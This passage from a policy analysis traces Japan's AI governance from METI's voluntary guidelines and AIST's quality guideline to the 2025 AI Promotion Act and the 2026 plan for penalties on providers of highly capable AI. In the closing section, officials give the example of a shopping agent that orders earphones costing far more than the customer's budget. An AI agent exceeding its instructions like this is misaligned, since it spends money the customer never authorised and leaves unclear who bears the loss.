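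The procedure works here because the website chose a demanding goal. The first model would have passed with a threshold of 60%. METI suggested only that developers select a suitable measure of fairness "where possible", and noted research by Fujitsu in which fair loan screening meant different things in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. Such differences are a good reason not to impose one formula, but this freedom also lets a company choose a measure on which its system already does well. The DataRobot speaker proposed that guidelines require companies to remove bias linked to things people cannot change, such as sex or race, and leave cases such as home address to the companies' judgement. Version 1.1 does not make this distinction. Applicants also might not see the original 30% and 18%, since the website need only consider publishing them.

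### The engineering companion

For technical detail, METI referred companies to the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), the English version of the second edition. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, wrote the guideline with the National Institute of Informatics and experts from companies and universities, on commission from NEDO, Japan's agency for energy and industrial technology. AIST published the first edition in June 2020, before METI's guidelines existed. The second followed in June 2021, the third in August 2022 and the fourth in December 2023. The fourth edition's English translation was still forthcoming in August 2026, according to the edition list on AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* web page.

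Adopting the guideline is also voluntary, but a company that adopts it is supposed to treat its normative provisions as requirements. METI's targets leave companies more choice.

Machine learning needs its own guidance because ordinary methods of software quality control do not transfer easily to it. AIST researchers 小西, 大岩 and 妹尾 (2022) explain in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* that it is sometimes hard even to specify what such software should do. They list hiring and credit decisions among the uses that affect people's livelihoods.

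According to the OECD's database entry *ML Quality Management Guideline* (2025), AIST divides quality into safety, performance and fairness, and classifies the goals for each by the nature of the product. A recruitment website would need a strict goal for fairness and a reasonable one for performance, while physical safety would hardly matter. These priorities would be different for an AI that helps to run a chemical plant.

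METI's own questions show how such goals could become checks. The developer would ask whether the training data contains enough applications from women in each occupation, and whether it reproduces old discrimination. METI would accept data that reflects the real world less faithfully to avoid reproducing that discrimination. To test the model, the developer would change one detail of an application at a time, such as the degree, and see how much the result changes. Once the system is in use, the website's operator would check whether the applicants still resemble those in the training data. AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* adds example cases and sheets for planning and recording the work.

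### Evidence of use

FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster agency, cited the first edition of AIST's guideline in guidance on AI in plant safety that it issued with METI and the health ministry in 2021. AI vendors had complained that they could not convince plant owners that their systems were reliable, and some owners would trust AI only with noncritical equipment. In May 2026, the *Data quality management guidebook* from Japan's AI Safety Institute still had an appendix on the guideline's fourth edition.

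The evidence that companies adopted METI's guidelines comes mainly from large companies with close links to the project. Fujitsu told METI's expert group in March 2022 that its AI ethics office reported directly to the president, who also attended meetings of an external ethics committee. These arrangements match several of the guidelines' targets, but Fujitsu had been working on AI ethics for more than three years, so the guidelines cannot have been the cause. METI had also interviewed Fujitsu while preparing them. Panasonic and Mercari presented their own work to the group. For Hitachi, *社会から信頼されるAIを実現するためのAIガバナンス* (美馬, 柳井 and 泉) records an event at which Izumi explained the guidelines, which is evidence of publicity rather than adoption. One of its Hitachi authors had taken part in METI's consultations on the draft guidelines.

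None of these accounts gives the number of companies that followed the guidelines. A lawyer based in Singapore told METI's group that about 75 companies had endorsed that country's voluntary framework early on, after a computer industry body ran a campaign to promote it. That figure doesn't measure changes in practice. In July 2021, one member of the group had asked for continuous monitoring of how companies used the guidelines and what problems they met, so that METI could revise the guidelines.

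### The worry about a checklist

One member of METI's expert group shared the companies' fear of a checklist that is voluntary only in name. According to Mizuho Research & Technologies, the member warned at the July 2021 meeting that large companies might force every target on their smaller suppliers. The secretariat promised to consider this when publicising the guidelines.

METI asked companies to understand the gist of each target and to treat the guidelines as a "companion" instead of following them rigidly. Companies can ignore or adapt the examples and decide which systems need a gap analysis. But the questions for that analysis fill 18 pages under 43 headings, and a purchasing department could easily paste them into a supplier questionnaire.

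During the consultation on Version 1.0 of the guidelines, one commenter reported that an audit firm was already selling assessments of AI proficiency, and wanted such services forbidden. METI replied only that it was working to make the guidelines widely understood. Members of the expert group supported procurement credit and wanted a common way for companies to show that they followed the guidelines, but a procurement officer can award points only for something that is easy to check.

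METI's protections therefore restrain METI much more than they restrain a large customer. This is hard to avoid in guidelines meant for use between businesses, and pressure from customers is not always bad. An employer might ask the recruitment website for its pass rates by sex, a step METI had left voluntary. But an employer that sent the website all 43 headings to tick would mostly create paperwork, and a small supplier would find it hard to refuse.

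## From voluntary guidelines to proposed penalties, 2023–2026

METI's guidelines remained a separate document for a little over two years. In 2023, a company that wanted official advice on AI also had to read two older MIC texts, one on developing AI (2017) and one on using it (2019). In April 2024, the two ministries merged all three documents, which predated ChatGPT, into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. Japan passed an AI law without penalties for companies in 2025, and the government began drafting such penalties in autumn 2026.

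### The AI Guidelines for Business

The merged guidelines list ten common principles, most of which appeared in the 2019 Social Principles, and add separate items for developers, providers and business users. An employer that buys a finished hiring tool could fall outside METI's action targets, but it now counts as a business user with its own tasks. Companies that work with the most advanced systems have further items from the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that the G7 agreed on in December 2023 under Japan's presidency.

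Much of agile governance survived the merger. In *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), the government's AI strategy team (AI戦略チーム) described the guidelines as goal-based and called them a "Living Document" that the ministries would update with many stakeholders. The team also repeated METI's argument that AI changes too fast for hard law and that agile governance works better. Company management is still supposed to run METI's governance cycle, and the action targets reappear, reworded, in an appendix.

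The ministries released version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone without asking at every step. Through a voluntary guideline, the ministries can advise companies on supervising an agent, but they cannot decide who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing. The government took up that question separately in November.

The next update is due in March 2027. An expert group has been revising the part on AI risks since August 2026, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). In three meetings, the group moved from a list of risks to a draft classification and a draft of the basic approach. The organisers published summaries of the discussion but withheld the secretariat's papers each time. This fits poorly with the aim of developing the document through wide participation, because outsiders cannot comment usefully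 on a classification they have not seen.

### The AI Promotion Act

The strategy team was less certain about soft law than its defence of the guidelines suggests. It recorded complaints that voluntary discipline might not reduce risks enough and that fair competition might require regulation. For developers of large general-purpose models, it suggested considering "co-regulation", in which a statute would set basic duties on risk management and disclosure, and a specialist body such as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would work out the details with companies. A few months earlier, four lawyers and a law professor in a ruling-party project team had examined the case for regulating the most capable models by law (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, 2024).

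The government chose a milder law. A study group under its AI Strategy Council met seven times from July 2024 and heard from fifteen researchers, companies and others, according to the official overview of its interim report. The group wanted a central body to direct AI policy, a national strategy, and state investigations followed by guidance and advice. The council approved the interim report in December 2024, and the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), is dated 4 February 2025. Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024) that the group wanted legal regulation only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily, but also wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information.

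The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. It created a headquarters made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, and required a national AI plan. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) sets out the provisions that matter most to companies:

- Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local policy.
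- Article 16 has the state collect information on AI research and use, and analyse cases in which improper purposes or methods have infringed people's rights or interests. It can then give companies "guidance, advice, information" and take other necessary measures.
- A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working as technology, society and foreign rules change, and to act if necessary.

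The law imposes no penalty on a company that ignores Article 7 or Article 16, so the government cannot compel answers to the questions it has a mandate to ask.

Article 13 provides for national guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, which the government adopted in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's summary of the draft outline listed four basic policies: a risk-based approach, active stakeholder involvement, end-to-end AI governance, and an "agile" response. "Agile" meant that the guidelines would encourage companies and citizens to act voluntarily, while AISI would carry out technical evaluations of AI models. The outline also assigned tasks to the state and local governments, including accountability for their own use of AI.

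Participation was again a weak point. The business federation 新経済連盟 (Japan Association of New Economy) objected in its comments on the draft AI plan of June 2026 that the government had allowed less than a week for responses. It asked for about a month and noted that it had made the same complaint about the Article 13 guidelines. Speed is one of the advantages of soft law, but METI's model also relied on companies and citizens having time to object.

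### Existing law and its gaps

The case for the Japanese approach is that it has always combined voluntary guidance on AI with binding laws that apply whether or not a company uses AI. As the AI戦略チーム pointed out, the health minister must approve high-risk medical devices before sale, and self-driving vehicles must meet statutory safety standards. Employment law forbids discrimination by sex, nationality or creed. For the AI credit scoring that METI described in 2020, a binding rule prohibits methods that could cause "unfair discrimination, prejudice" or other serious disadvantage, so at least in consumer credit, fairness is no longer left to each company's own goals.

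Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, calls Japan the most permissive major economy on AI regulation and says companies face no consequences for ignoring official advice. Companies face none under the Promotion Act, but calling Japan the most permissive leaves out its sectoral laws.

Sectoral law works best where a regulator already knows the activity and can identify who has been harmed, which is less true of hiring. In 2024 the strategy team reported that employers used AI to screen video interviews but had a person check every applicant the system rejected. The team described AI as a tool supporting human judgement and noted that nobody was considering a change in the law. This reassurance depends on employers continuing the checks.

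There is a larger gap in the regulation of highly capable general-purpose models. The government convened a working group on the legal framework in October 2026, and one member pointed out that sectoral laws apply close to the point of use, leaving the development and testing of models unregulated. Members also found that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not others. The article refers to infringements that have already occurred, so one member questioned whether the state could demand a report when there was only a danger of harm. For example, a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers may not yet have infringed anyone's rights.

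The government itself provided the most direct evidence against relying on cooperation. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that the working group wrote in its November outline that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. The group did not identify or count the companies or inquiries, so it is unclear how common refusal was. But even a few refusals matter, because the regulator depends on companies for information.

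### The amendment plan of autumn 2026

The working group first met on 28 October. Its seven members were three professors, two lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Three of the seven had helped write the 2024 draft on regulating frontier models. The Cabinet Office asked the group to consider how the law should deal with highly capable AI that could seriously endanger life if people misused it or it behaved unexpectedly.

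Some members wanted binding disclosure, and some raised the possibility of emergency orders or direct penalties where public safety was at stake. Others warned against treating every problem as a matter for AI law. They argued that a company that cannot tell whether a rule applies to it may become too cautious, and that rules Japan cannot enforce abroad would mainly burden Japanese companies.

On 11 November the secretariat proposed a way to limit the law's scope. It divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into specified risks and all others. It saw a strong need for hard law only for specified risks from highly capable AI. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the rest. METI's 2021 judgement against general binding rules thus still applied to most AI, but the exception now depended on capability, which METI had not used as a criterion.

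#### What the companies wanted

The group heard from six companies that day: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office withheld the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. Three of the published submissions show where the industry agreed and disagreed.

Anthropic Japan told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models, including binding requirements to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted one model evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards any legal duty.

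Google advised against a "rigid approach" and opposed duties that apply before a company offers its AI. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to match existing reporting on cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its country of origin, or whether it publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour).

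SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted equal treatment for services from abroad, because otherwise companies in Japan would bear the cost of safety. These positions follow each company's commercial interests fairly closely, but a developer's support for binding rules on itself is a marked change from the industry opinions METI relied on in 2021.

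#### The outline of 18 November

A week later the group circulated an outline for the amendment. It described regulating AI development or use as such as "not appropriate" and saw no need to change the policy of promoting both. It also rejected a single law for all AI risks. Within those limits, it listed five things for the law to contain:

1. a duty on providers to take measures that protect people from the specified risks;
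2. a duty to report serious harm, together with a state power to demand reports;
3. state powers to recommend safety measures and then to order them;
4. penalties for breaching the reporting duties or defying an order;
5. a larger role for AISI, which already evaluates the safety of models.

The risks are misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, and unexpected AI behaviour that could seriously disrupt society.

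The group called its penalties "indirect". If a provider offered a model that can help with cyberattacks and neglected its safeguards, it would breach its safety duty, but the breach alone would bring no penalty. Officials would first have to demand a report or tell the provider what to fix, and it would risk punishment only if it refused. The exact trigger is unclear because the outline's list attaches penalties to defying an order, while its explanation also mentions ignoring a recommendation.

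This design leaves companies free to choose their own safety methods, as METI's goal-based regulation did. Refusal is also easier to prove than inadequate safety engineering. In 2020 METI wanted to spare companies that reported accidents and cooperated, and indirect penalties have a similar effect. But a careless provider can wait until the government notices a problem. With highly capable AI, the first serious incident may come before the first order, so the design depends heavily on AISI finding weaknesses early.

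The outline set no numerical threshold for capability. The group had compared the EU's computing threshold with the one in California and other American states, which is ten times higher. One member objected that the amount of computing needed would fall, so the law would also have to measure what models can do. Specialised services with little inherent risk might be exempt. The group thought that when a company merely builds another provider's AI into its own product, the upstream provider should normally take the safety measures.

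Foreign companies would "naturally" be covered if people in Japan used their service to a certain extent. The group wanted the rules to match those of other countries, avoid duplicate reports and protect trade secrets. It has not yet explained how Japan would enforce an order against a provider with no staff or assets in the country.

#### The draft bill

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the bill would strengthen the state's authority and require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks. According to Jiji, the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The bill would also create a duty to report serious accidents, according to a Kyodo report summarised in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法：要求企业防范AI失控，违者将受处罚* (2026).

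Faisal reports that businesses that disobey government orders would face fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and that individuals would face up to one year in prison. He also mentions on-site inspections. The figures are unconfirmed, because Jiji's report contains no amounts and the working group had left them open nine days earlier. If they are right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million. A large developer could pay it easily, though its managers might worry more about a prison term.

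The government intends to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet. In early December the bill was only an outline, so companies still faced no penalties under the 2025 Act.

### The review of laws that impede AI

While one group drafted new duties, others looked for existing duties to remove. The government plans to examine more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make AI easier to use (Ziegler, 2026, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*). An expert panel on AI and digital reform first met on 24 November, with METI officials among the observers.

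The panel's first subject is work legally reserved for qualified people, such as lawyers and tax accountants. 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か 政府の専門調査会が初会合、資格業務の線引きも論点* (2026) reports that officials preparing the review distinguish a professional's use of AI as an aid, which is usually acceptable, from a service that offers the public a substitute for the professional. Other rules under review include one requiring at least two doctors to read certain screening images. Officials are considering whether one doctor would be enough and plan to test workflows that use AI.

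One draft principle is that organisations should generally use AI if it proves at least as accurate or safe as a person. People should still be able to find out that AI is involved and ask for human help. To illustrate the possible savings, officials cited a city that used satellite images and AI to check the area farmers had planted. This cut the staff required from about 300 to 40 and the working time from about 2,100 hours to 320. These figures don't show whether the AI was as accurate as the staff.

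The panel's other subject is liability for AI agents. In the officials' example, a customer tells a shopping agent to buy earphones for no more than 20,000 yen, and it orders a pair for 50,000. Japanese civil law has rules for a human agent who exceeds instructions, but an AI cannot hold legal rights or duties. The officials want to prevent a "responsibility gap". They listed possible responsibilities for the developer, the service provider and the customer but did not decide who should pay, and the work will continue into 2027.

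The review closely resembles METI's 2020 programme. One of the expert panel's five draft principles is "agile improvement". In June 2026, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council called for a move from detailed specifications to rules based on performance and results. Their paper, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026), also called for new or stricter rules where the risks required them, much as METI had paired governance for innovation with governance of innovation.

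The clearest documented connection is the government committee that was created in 2021 and then adopted agile governance as a common principle. The committee began reviewing "analog" rules, such as those requiring visual inspection or a person permanently on site. METI had criticised the same kind of rule in 2020. By November 2026, officials counted about 99% of the necessary national changes as complete, and they now want to revisit the rules with AI in mind.
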